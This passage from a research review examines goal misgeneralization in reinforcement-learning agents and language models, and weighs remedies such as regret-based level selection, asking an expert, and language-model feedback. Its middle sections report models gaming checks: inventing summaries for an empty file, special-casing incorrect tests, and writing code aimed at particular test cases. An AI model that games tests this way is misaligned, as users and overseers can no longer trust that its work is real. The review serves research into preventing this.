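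Shi and colleagues define one reward function for answerable and unanswerable problems, and it already favours refusing the unanswerable ones. Standard training contained no unanswerable problems, so that part of the function never applied. Adding some changed the models' behaviour without any change to the function, much as moving the coin in some training levels changed the agent's behaviour in CoinRun. This suggests that the missing problems caused the overconfident answers, whereas Shi and colleagues blame the reward for failing to discourage them.

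Their criticism is stronger for problems that have an answer but are too hard for the model. "I don't know" earns 0 on these problems, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns more on average. If the designer wants the model to admit ignorance there too, the reward is wrong in situations that came up in training. The reward was therefore correct for problems with missing information but arguably wrong for problems that were too hard, and the incentive to guess probably contributed to the loss of refusals.

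The models stayed competent at mathematics. It is less clear whether they could recognize an unanswerable problem, because most rarely refused even before training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's initial refusal rate of 30% suggests that it sometimes could. Training with the mixture started from the original models, so it does not show how quickly the already trained models would have learned to refuse. The scoring counted only the exact reply "I don't know" as a refusal, so a model that explained what was missing in other words would have received no credit.

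### Searching because of a tag

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a correlation, as in the game experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems, and let it search the web or run Python code. The reward was 1 if the final answer was right and 0 otherwise. A second language model checked each answer against the known one, and may occasionally have made mistakes.

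In each training run, the researchers attached the same cue to every factual question. One cue looked like a label from a web index, another was the tag "[REFERENCE]", and a third was an instruction to put the final answer between two markers. None gave any information about whether a search was necessary. The researchers trained with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If answers that use a search are right more often, GRPO makes the model more likely to search when it sees similar text, including the cue.

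The test compared the same maths problems with and without the cue. The training problems come from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a separate set of school problems.

| Cue | Test problems | Searches with cue | Searches without cue | Accuracy with cue | Accuracy without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Web-index label | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | 53.4% | 54.0% |
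| Reference tag | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | 86.4% | 89.2% |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | 56.4% | 57.8% |
| Answer markers | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 93.4% |
| Answer markers | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | 48.8% | 57.4% |

Before training, the model searched on fewer than 1% of these problems, with or without the cue. Training without a cue raised the rate to at most 3.9%. The planted correlation therefore accounts for most of the needless searches.

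The model usually stayed competent. With the web-index label, it searched on 40.1% of the school problems but lost only 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, presumably because it could ignore what it found. The answer markers lowered accuracy more. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 11.8 points, but the model searched on only 9.5% of the problems, so needless searches cannot be the whole reason.

Whether this is a failure under a correct reward depends on what the designer wants. If only right answers matter, the reward is correct, but the web-index label caused hardly any failure. If needless searches are also a fault, the reward is incomplete because it never penalizes them. To remedy this, the researchers added such a penalty, which changed the reward. Still, an incomplete reward cannot explain why the model searched when a problem had the tag but not when the same problem lacked it. Searching when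 the tag is present is also more like a habit than a goal, since the model goes on to solve the problem.

Yang and colleagues then weakened the correlation by attaching the answer markers to some maths problems as well. When 80% of the marked questions were factual, the markers still raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 percentage points. At 70%, they had no effect. The model therefore still used the shortcut when one marked question in five was a maths problem, whereas in CoinRun, breaking the correlation in 2% of levels was enough to greatly reduce the failure. The difference would make sense if a needless search does little harm. The sharp drop between 80% and 70% may be partly due to chance, since each condition used one random seed.

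In the reverse experiment, attaching cues that suggested programming to the maths problems did not make the model run much more Python on factual questions. The researchers point out that the model had improved from about 45% to 75% on the factual questions over 30 training steps, but had hardly improved on the maths. They conclude that a shortcut forms only for a tool the model has learned to use well. The comparison involves only two tools, which also differ in their tasks and cues, so it supports this explanation but does not establish it. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since programming cues attached to the factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points.

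Reinforcement learning can also make a model rely less on spurious features. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) measured this reliance in models' reasoning during training with verifiable rewards. In one group of models, the measure fell from 39% to around 17% over 2,000 training steps. The two findings are compatible because training may reduce reliance on features that don't help earn the reward while increasing reliance on a feature that correlates with the reward, such as a planted tag.

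### Cheating after reasoning training

Language models trained on maths and code sometimes cheat at later tasks, which could be another sign that they learned a wrong goal from correct rewards. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something its users do not want. In one, the model has to summarize several articles, but one file is empty. A program checks only the format, so the model can pass by making up a summary for the empty file.

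The researchers compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had trained the second model from the first using reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model cheated more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase across pairs was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, because some of the earlier models made too little progress in the harder settings to be able to cheat.

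All four of the later models were trained with verifiable rewards, but some were also trained with reward models, and nobody has shown that their rewards were correct. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues give two possible explanations but cannot distinguish between them. Training may have rewarded similar cheating, in which case the reward was flawed. Or it may have taught a general style of reasoning that makes cheating more likely, which could happen even with correct rewards. There is some evidence for the first explanation in one widely used model. According to the same paper, Anthropic attributes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of writing code for particular test cases at least partly to training that rewarded this behaviour.

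### Keeping only the honest answers

An experiment by Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, shows that a model can learn to cheat more even if its training data contain no successful cheating. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test. An honest program fails that test, while a cheating one treats its input as a special case. The researchers built their training data as follows:

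1. They added an instruction telling the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat. With this instruction, it cheated 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten responses to each problem and kept only honest ones. A language model did most of the checking, and one of the researchers removed two or three cheating programs it had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. They deleted the instruction to cheat and trained the model to give the honest responses without it.

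The trained model cheated significantly more than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in the training data, cheating fell. The difference probably comes from the reasoning the model wrote before each program. In 32% of the honest examples, the model wrote that it intended to pass the tests, and in 20% it noted that a test was wrong. In some, it considered a special case and then wrote the correct program anyway. Training without the instruction taught the model to think this way unprompted.

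The same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. But in every model, deleting the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. This suggests that the effect does not depend only on hidden patterns that a model can pick up from its own outputs.

This was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce chosen examples, so it does not directly show what reinforcement learning would do. Selecting the examples worked like a correct reward for the final program, but it ignored the reasoning. Reasoning about how to pass the tests therefore accompanied approved answers, which resembles a spurious correlation. Cheating also takes some competence, since the model has to notice the incorrect test and write code that passes it.

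Azarbal and colleagues nevertheless distinguish their result from goal misgeneralization, because their training and test problems came from the same distribution. A commenter on the post argues that the distribution still shifted, since the filter removed every cheating response from training but not from the test. In CoinRun, by contrast, the levels changed between training and test.

The researchers say that deleting an instruction in this way is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. They worry more broadly that any training that makes a model think more about cheating might have a similar effect, however well the reward detects cheating. Several readers suggested training on the programs without the reasoning. If cheating did not increase, that would confirm that the reasoning was the cause.

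## What prevents the failure?

A more accurate reward cannot prevent goal misgeneralization if the training situations stay the same, because an agent that pursues the proxy goal still earns nearly all the available reward. A remedy has to add information that distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy goal.

The most direct remedy is to train the agent, with the correct reward, in situations where the spurious correlation does not hold. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun levels, and Shah and colleagues independently found that varying the coin's position works. The remedies for policy confounding, such as larger replay buffers, random actions and the advantage function, similarly preserve or strengthen what the agent learns from unusual situations.

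Both teams knew what to vary, because CoinRun puts the coin at the right-hand end of every level by default and they had set out to test the effect of moving it. A designer who does not know the proxy goal can let the training process search for situations that distinguish it from the intended goal, if the process can generate those situations and reward the agent correctly in them. Otherwise, information about the intended goal has to come from another source, such as a person's choice, an expert's actions or a language model's judgement.

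### Training against the worst case

Because ordinary training gives rare levels so little weight, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose the levels. The adversary is a program that looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, meaning that its return falls far short of the best possible. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy π with the lowest regret against the worst mix of levels that the adversary could choose:

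min over π of [ max over Λ of G(π; Λ) ]

Here Λ is a mix of levels and G(π; Λ) is the policy's average regret on that mix.

Suppose a policy loses 0.6 in mazes where the cheese is far from the corner, and nothing in other mazes. If such mazes make up 1% of training, the average loss is 0.006, which is too small to matter to a training process with a tolerance of ε = 0.02. An adversary that selects only such mazes raises the average loss to 0.6. It chooses mazes only by how much return the policy loses, so it does not need a description of the proxy goal.

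By Theorem 2 of the same paper, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible has an average return within ε of the best possible under every mix of levels, including the one in deployment. In the numerical example for Theorem 1, a tolerance of 0.02 allowed a loss of more than 0.45 in deployment, whereas a minimax-regret policy with the same tolerance can lose at most 0.02.

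The proof is short. The policy observes which level it is in, so a single policy can take the best course in every level. That policy has no regret anywhere, which means that the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of this has a worst-case regret of at most ε. The deployment mix is one of the mixes that the adversary could have chosen, so

G(π; Λ_deploy) ≤ max over Λ of G(π; Λ) ≤ ε.

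The proof does not use the proxy goal, so the theorem also rules out large losses from capability failures. However, the result is close to a restatement of the definition of minimax regret. The researchers also prove the converse: a policy that is within ε of the best under every mix must be within ε of the lowest worst-case regret. Together, the two results identify what training should aim for, but they do not show that training can achieve it. A given tolerance is also much harder to reach than in ordinary training, because the policy must lose no more than ε in every level, even one that appears once in a million.

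### Conditions on the guarantee

The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose. If no available maze has the cheese outside the corner, a policy that always goes to the corner has zero regret, and the theorem does not limit its losses on other mazes.

If the adversary finds only a mix whose regret is within η of the worst, the guarantee weakens, and the limit on the loss in deployment rises from ε to ε + η. For example, with ε = 0.02 and η = 0.1, the limit is 0.12.

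A larger problem arises when the policy cannot observe everything about its level. Suppose two dark mazes look identical to the mouse but have the cheese at opposite ends, so that any policy has a regret of at least 0.3 in one of them. The minimax standard counts only the worst-case regret, so a policy with a regret of 0.3 in a well-lit maze is no worse by that standard than one that solves the maze perfectly. Nothing in the training objective then favors improving it. If all the deployment mazes are well lit, the limit on regret becomes ε + 0.3. As a possible fix, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest comparing policies that do equally well in the worst levels by how they do in the next worst, and so on.

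Choosing levels by regret keeps impossible mazes out of the adversary's collection, because regret is always 0 in them. The researchers also tried a seemingly simpler rule, choosing the levels where the agent scores lowest, and the collection filled up with impossible mazes. In the corner maze game, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18% of the usual levels. With most training mixes, such levels made up around 80% of the adversary's collection under this rule. The agents failed to learn even the usual levels, probably because they almost never received a reward.

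### Searching for high-regret levels

In practice, an adversary cannot examine every level or calculate every policy's regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two existing methods to approximate an adversary that could, and compared them with ordinary training on randomly drawn levels.

The first method, prioritized level replay, keeps a collection of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it draws new levels from the ordinary training mix, estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps those with the highest estimates. In other rounds it trains the agent on levels from the collection and updates their estimates. This version never trains the agent on newly drawn levels.

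The second method, ACCEL, also edits the levels it replays. In the main experiments, it made 12 small random changes at a time, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. None of these changes turned a usual level into a distinguishing one. But if the collection contained one maze with the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL could make many variants of it.

Both methods estimate the agent's regret in each level by subtracting its current average return from the best possible return. The practical estimate of the best possible return is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the exact maximum with a program that solves each maze.

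### Results in the three grid games

In the corner maze game, both regret-based methods avoided the failure when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, while ordinary training needed about 10%. Both methods did so with every regret estimate used, and some combinations of method and estimate succeeded with fewer distinguishing levels.

Level editing with exact regret was the strongest combination. It was robust in all three games at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels that the researchers tried, down to 0.001%. Such levels rarely appeared at that share, but ACCEL replayed and edited the few it found, giving them far more weight than ordinary training would have. Every other combination failed below some share, and level replay with the practical estimate was the least robust of the regret-based ones.

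These failures do not contradict Theorem 2, which assumes an adversary that can pick any available level. A method that relies on the ordinary mix for distinguishing levels has nothing to amplify if the mix contains none. When the researchers let ACCEL's edits move the cheese anywhere in the maze, ACCEL prevented the failure even with no distinguishing levels in the original mix. The designers had supplied the missing variety through those edits, though.

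In another test, the distinguishing levels had the cheese only within a small square around the corner, and the researchers tested the agents on levels with the cheese anywhere. Agents from ordinary training did badly whatever the size of the square, but those trained with regret-based methods learned to find the cheese in some cases. The adversary therefore does not always need training levels like those in deployment.

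In the two cheese games, a run with the regret-based methods took about 80 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 40 for ordinary training, because the agent had to play extra levels to measure its regret. Longer ordinary training would not have been a good substitute. In Cheese on a Dish, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training prevented the failure less well at very low shares than 200 million steps of most of the regret-based methods.

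The researchers took one corner-maze agent from each training condition and tested it with the cheese at 122 positions in the same maze. Agents trained with stronger methods could reach more of the positions, but some agents still consistently failed at certain positions, which an average score over many mazes would hide.

This evidence comes from three small games that one team built. The team was testing regret-based level selection, which one of its members, Michael Dennis of Google DeepMind, had helped introduce in 2020.

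### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, level editing with the practical estimate did worse than training on random levels. The adversary chose distinguishing levels no more often than they appeared in the ordinary mix, so it did not stop the agent from collecting too many keys.

This probably happens because the practical estimate measures regret against the agent's own best result. Suppose the agent hoards keys and has never opened more than one chest in a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests. If it still opens one chest each time, its best and current results are equal, so its estimated regret is 0 even though it misses two chests. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, it may average 2.5 chests and have once opened 3, for an estimated regret of 0.5. The adversary will choose the second maze, where the agent is already doing well.

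In a distinguishing maze, the agent is unlikely to open all three chests by luck, because there are so few chests. In the cheese games, however, a wandering mouse may stumble on the cheese once, which is enough to show how much it usually loses. The bad estimates hurt level editing more than level replay, apparently because level editing is more flexible and could go further in the wrong direction.

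Exact regret solved the problem, but calculating it took a program written specifically for these mazes, which compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each one. Few real tasks allow such a calculation, and when one does, a designer could often use the program instead of training an agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a second agent to estimate the best achievable return, or using the critic's predictions. But the critic learns from the agent's experience, so it could make the same mistake.

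### The reward must be right in rare levels

Minimax-regret training also relies on the reward function being correct in the rare levels that the adversary finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases.

A regret-seeking adversary that exposes a wrong goal would also amplify a wrong reward. Suppose a bug in a maze game gives a large reward for touching a particular wall, but only in one very rare layout. Ordinary training would hardly be affected. The adversary, however, would select that layout because a mouse heading for the cheese there misses the large reward, and it would keep presenting the layout until the mouse learned to touch the wall.

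This makes the method better suited to games and simulations, where code computes the reward, than to tasks that need a reward model. A reward model usually has the least data about rare situations, and its errors there could lead the adversary to choose those situations. The paper argues that the approach should improve as AI systems become more capable, because they will also make better adversaries. That seems right for finding distinguishing levels, but a better adversary would also be better at finding mistakes in the reward.

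### Choosing between reward hypotheses

Sometimes an agent can enter changed situations before it is deployed, but nobody can supply rewards there. Armstrong and colleagues built the agent ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) for this case. It belongs to a family of methods that learn several explanations of the training data and look for ones that make different predictions on new data.

The researchers tested it on CoinRun as follows:

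1. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and recorded which situations gave a reward.
2. It explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, mostly moving right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each. It received no rewards.
3. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two candidate reward functions. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin.
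4. A person could look at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and choose the right one.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

The researchers also made a "prudent" version that skips the human choice and maximizes the average of the two candidates. They tested all the agents on 50,000 new levels:

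| Agent | Levels in which it collected the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that moves and jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent, without the human choice | 65.42% |
| ACE agent, with the human choice | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a more than fourfold improvement because the ACE agent beat the script by 16.20 percentage points, while the standard agent beat it by 3.63. The ACE agent's coin collection rate was 12.57 percentage points higher than the standard agent's, but it still missed the coin in 28.3% of the levels. The comparison did not include an agent trained with the true reward on the same levels, so it is unclear how many of these misses came from a wrong goal and how many from monsters and lava.

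Individual episodes support the claim that the agent's goal changed. In the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin. In another level, the standard agent stayed away from some monsters, while the ACE agent jumped straight to a coin beside them and ended the level before the monsters could reach the agent.

The unrewarded images and one human choice between two pictures provided the information that separated the two goals. Making that choice takes much less human effort than labelling thousands of levels. But the method works only if one of the candidates is correct, and CoinRun has an unusually obvious pair. In a richer environment, many features could accompany the reward, and the intended one might not be among the candidates. The prudent version avoids relying on a single candidate but has the same limitation.

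ACE is a proprietary algorithm of Aligned AI, the company where two of the researchers worked, so this evidence comes from people with a commercial interest. The paper does not explain how ACE produces its two candidates, so other researchers could not reproduce the result from the paper alone.

### Asking an expert

Another approach is to leave the flawed policy unchanged but let the agent ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this on CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent on the usual levels and another, the expert, on levels with randomly placed coins. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and at any step it could ask the expert to choose its action.

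The agent needs a rule for deciding when to ask for help. Some of the rules used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. One, for example, had the agent ask whenever the probability of its most likely action was below a threshold. The researchers set the thresholds using the agent's behaviour on the usual levels. Five rules of this kind all did better than no help, and they did not differ significantly from each other.

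However, the agent mostly asked for help after it had reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it came to the coin, even though the coin's position was what had changed. An agent that confidently pursues a wrong goal has little uncertainty until the expected reward fails to arrive.

The researchers then used Deep SVDD to detect unusual observations. This method trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point, so inputs mapped further away count as unusual. On the raw screen images, it was barely better than the uncertainty rules, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did better on the agent's internal features, the numbers in the second-to-last layer of its network.

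None of these rules beat asking the expert for help at random. An agent that asked with a fixed probability at every step did significantly better than the uncertainty rules, and about as well as the best rule for unusual observations. Any advice from an expert who knows where to go will raise the score, so a rule can beat an agent without help even if it doesn't detect the right moments to ask. Random asking probably did well because it brought in the expert early in the level, before the agent had run past the coin.

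### Why the agent asked at the wrong times

To see whether a better rule was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules directly on the levels with randomly placed coins. Both did far better than all the other rules, and even better than the expert playing alone. A designer without access to such levels could not train rules this way, but the results show how much room there is for improvement.

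One trained rule took the screen as input and triggered a request for help in 11.4% of steps with a coin and in none without one. The other took only the agent's internal features as input and triggered a request in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without one. These requests came mostly near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. The researchers conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all.

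This is relevant to the sceptic's suggestion that the coin agent may be unable to recognize coins. If the conclusion is right, the agent's goal is wrong partly because training never required it to tell coins from background. The evidence is indirect, because a rule might not use a coin signal if asking near ledges already worked well. The network could also represent the coin in earlier layers that the rule did not receive. Still, the finding suggests a general difficulty for safeguards that monitor an agent's internal features, because training may have discarded the feature that distinguishes the intended goal.

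In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to 19 environments, including 11 Procgen games and 5 simulated robot tasks. They also reduced the agent's reward when it used the expert, by up to the average reward per step, whereas the earlier study had only counted requests. They compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 learned rules.

No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a well-chosen probability, again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Rules trained directly on the test levels did substantially better in 10 environments, which suggests that the existing rules were too simple. Rules that used uncertainty beat Deep SVDD in 10 environments, although Deep SVDD on internal features had done better in the first study.

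Danesh and colleagues chose a threshold without seeing the test levels by simulating the test. They trained a deliberately weak agent on only a few levels, then let it request help from the ordinary agent on the normal training levels. The threshold that worked best in this simulation was usually a good choice for the real test, but less so in CoinRun.

The same four researchers carried out both studies, so the second is not an independent repeat of the first. The second also tests a broader problem. Its version of CoinRun changes the difficulty of the levels instead of moving the coin, so an agent that needs help there may have the right goal but lack skill.

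### A guarantee for agents with a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) argues that an agent that learns only by trying actions cannot avoid irreparable mistakes, because any untried action could turn out very well or very badly. A supervisor can warn the agent about an action without anyone having to try it.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove a regret guarantee for an agent that starts with no knowledge, is never reset and may never see the same situation twice. At each of T steps, the agent can ask what a mentor would do. It mostly follows a standard learning method, but asks when its situation is too different from earlier ones. Its regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point minus the total the agent earns.

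They show that both the regret and the number of questions can grow more slowly than T. As T increases, the agent's average loss per step relative to its mentor therefore approaches zero, and so does the share of steps at which it asks the mentor for help.

The guarantee weakens quickly as situations take more numbers to describe, and a screen image contains thousands of numbers. If a situation takes n numbers to describe, the bound on regret over T steps grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Over a million steps, and leaving out constant factors, the bound averages about 0.03 per step for n = 1 but about 0.53 for n = 10.

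The proof also assumes that the agent can measure how similar two situations are, and that what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. For goal misgeneralization, most of the difficulty is in finding such a measure. Two CoinRun screens that differ only in the coin's position have nearly identical pixels but may require different actions. An agent that treated them as similar would not ask for help. Trinh and colleagues' results show that ordinary measures of unfamiliarity can fail in this way.

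When asking an expert for help works, all the information about the intended goal comes from the expert. The agent does not need to learn that goal, since it can follow the expert's actions in situations where its own goal would make it act wrongly. So someone must already know what to do in those situations and be available in time.

### Stating the goal in words

A description of the task is another possible source of information. Giulio Starace's master's thesis, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces* (2023), investigates policies that receive a written goal as part of their input. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the aim is to shift the agent's inductive bias towards the intended goal. An agent told to "get the coin" might then look for the coin when it is somewhere unexpected.

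The words can help only if the policy has another way to learn what they mean. If every training level comes with the same sentence and has the coin at the end, the policy can ignore the sentence or treat it as an instruction to run right. Training on other tasks might prevent this. For instance, if the agent also has to fetch gems and keys from many places on request, connecting an object's name with the object helps it earn reward. A network trained on large amounts of text and images might already make this connection. In both cases, the extra information comes from data in which the word and the proxy don't always occur together.

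### Feedback from a language model

A language model can instead judge the agent's behaviour against a description of the goal. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried this with GPT-4 Turbo, a now outdated OpenAI model, in the Procgen maze with cheese near the upper right corner.

The researchers trained a maze agent on the true reward for 50 million steps, then gave GPT-4 Turbo examples of its behaviour and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 Turbo responded that the agent could be learning the cheese's location. The researchers followed its suggestion to vary that location and recorded the agent in 158 mazes where the cheese could be anywhere.

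The model then compared 1,800 pairs of these recordings. It tended to favour whichever recording came second, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged its preferences. They fitted a reward model to these averages, then trained the agent for another 25 million steps in the original mazes, using this reward model in place of the true reward.

The researchers report results for ten sizes of cheese region. With seven of them, the agent did better than one trained only on the true reward when tested in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. With the other three, it did about the same. The gain was largest for a region of size 4, and the agent always kept its full score in the training mazes. The researchers describe training one agent with each method, so differences between random seeds could explain some of the smaller gains.

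GPT-4 Turbo was much better at judging routes than at finding them. It correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese for 77 of 100 routes, half of which did reach it. But it solved only 10% of mazes, and the ones it solved all needed three moves or fewer. Nait El Barj and Sautory see this as a hopeful sign that a supervisor need not be able to do the task it supervises. However, guessing would have been right about half the time, so the model's judgement was far from reliable.

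The researchers stated in their prompt to the language model that the mouse was supposed to reach the cheese, including in other kinds of maze. The model identified location as a possible confounding feature and applied the stated goal to mazes for which the agent received no reward. The method also replaces a correct reward with a learned one, so the reward model may have picked up a spurious correlation of its own.

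The method brought no improvement when the agent's further training used only mazes with the cheese in the corner. The reward model had learned from mazes with the cheese elsewhere, but in the agent's mazes, going to the corner and going to the cheese were the same thing. Rewarding the agent for going to the cheese therefore could not teach it anything that the original reward had not.
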